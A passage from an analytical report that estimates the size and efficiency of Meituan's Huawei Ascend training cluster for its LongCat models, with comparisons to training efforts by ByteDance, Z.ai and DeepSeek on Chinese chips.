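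Meituan has not named the chip, but Huawei is almost certainly the supplier, because Meituan said it used Huawei's communication library, the software that moves data between Ascend chips. The number of chips is less clear. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports Meituan's claim of a 50,000-card cluster, and *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练* (王) gives more than 50,000. Meituan's own model documentation, *LongCat-2.0*, mentions only "AI ASIC superpods" and gives no count.

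A "card" could be a complete 910C or one of its two dies, because software can treat each die as a separate processor. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes the accelerators in its production cluster as having about 60 GB of available memory. That fits a single 910C die, which has 64 GB, much better than a complete 910C, which has 128 GB. It also fits the older 910B, which has one die and 64 GB. xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that identifying the chip as a 910C is an inference from clues like this one, which neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed.

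Meituan's training speed provides another check. The company reported processing more than a trillion tokens a day. At six operations per active weight for each token, that requires:

6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

This works out to 67 trillion useful operations per second for each of the 50,000 cards. The 910C's 16-bit peak is about 752 trillion operations per second per card, or 376 trillion per die.

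| What a "card" is | Packages | H100e at peak | Share of peak achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole 910C | 50,000 | 38,500 | 9% |
| One die of a 910C | 25,000 | 19,250 | 18% |
| A 910B | 50,000 | 17,500 | 19% |

The 50,000 figure most likely refers to dies. This reading fits the memory figure, gives a more believable efficiency, and is consistent with the term "superpods", which suggests Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix. The cluster would then have about 19,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of the computing power at Horinger. Counting the 50,000 as complete 910Cs would double that estimate.

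xyzlabs reports that Meituan used more than 30% of the chips' peak, which is well above 18%. Both figures could be right if only part of the cluster worked on the main run. At 30%, about 30,000 dies, or 15,000 packages, would be enough for a trillion tokens a day. The calculation also leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, so the true efficiency was probably somewhat higher than 18%.

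### Peak and achieved performance

DeepSeek's V3 training run averaged 343 trillion useful operations per second on each H800. At that rate, Meituan would have needed about 9,700 H800s to process its trillion tokens a day. If Meituan used 25,000 910Cs, their combined peak performance equaled that of 19,250 H100s, but their actual output matched that of only about half as many H800s.

The difference mostly comes from the number format. DeepSeek used 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak, and Meituan used about 18% of the 910C's 16-bit peak. The 910C has no native 8-bit mode, although its H100e value assumes one. A developer who can train with 8-bit numbers therefore gets twice the speed from an H800 but no such gain from a 910C. The Ascend 950 has an 8-bit mode with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second, so it could be about a third faster than the 910C for this kind of training, despite its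 lower H100e value.

Reliability was the other obstacle. According to 杨, Meituan cut the average daily failure rate by more than 70% and raised by half the share of peak performance it achieved. The company says it never had to return to an earlier version of the model during training on more than 35 trillion tokens. That training would take about 35 days at a trillion tokens a day, and three times as many operations as training DeepSeek's V3.

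In November, Meituan released LongCat-2.5, another model with 1.6 trillion weights trained entirely on Chinese hardware, according to Techkoll's *Meituan släpper öppna vikter till LongCat-2.5, tränad på kinesiska chip* (2026). It scored 88.4, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, on Terminal Bench, which tests how well models carry out tasks on a computer. Meituan still has some Nvidia chips. The experiments in *DORA* (2026), a paper on its training software, ran partly on 128 H800s.

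### ByteDance, Z.ai and DeepSeek

ByteDance has pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026). Pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, is the first and usually the longest stage of training. ByteDance has more access to Nvidia chips than most Chinese companies, so its use of domestic ones is good evidence that they work. But the chips' maker and number are not public, and ByteDance describes the experience as preparation for larger runs on the next generation of Chinese processors.

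Z.ai also gives no speed or chip count for its claim that it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Ascends. If the model needed about as much training as GLM-5, a 60-day run would take an estimated 3,900 H800s. At the speed Meituan achieved, that corresponds to about 20,000 dies, or 10,000 910Cs. Z.ai reportedly runs clusters of more than 10,000 chips, and one of these would be just large enough.

DeepSeek has reported much higher efficiency on Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, but only for a single operation. In November it published software that reached up to 98.5% of the chip's theoretical peak on the operation a model uses to select the relevant parts of a user's input. A training run also includes many slower operations and time spent moving data and recovering from faults. DeepSeek's latest flagship model, V4-Pro, used Chinese chips only for inference, according to Shen.

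Other researchers have trained V4-Pro further on Ascends. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes adjusting all 1.6 trillion of the model's weights on a single CloudMatrix. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 26 TB for this model, and the system's 384 chips have 49 TB. The paper lists memory, communication between experts and slow basic operations among the main bottlenecks. The result shows that a small group can adapt a leading model on about 300 H100e, but not that it could have created one, because training a model from the beginning is far more work.

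The largest American training runs may still be too large for clusters like Meituan's. ByteDance's researchers estimate that leading foreign laboratories use nearly 200 trillion tokens for pre-training. At a trillion tokens a day, Meituan's cluster would need more than six months to process that many tokens, even for a model that uses only 48 billion weights at a time.
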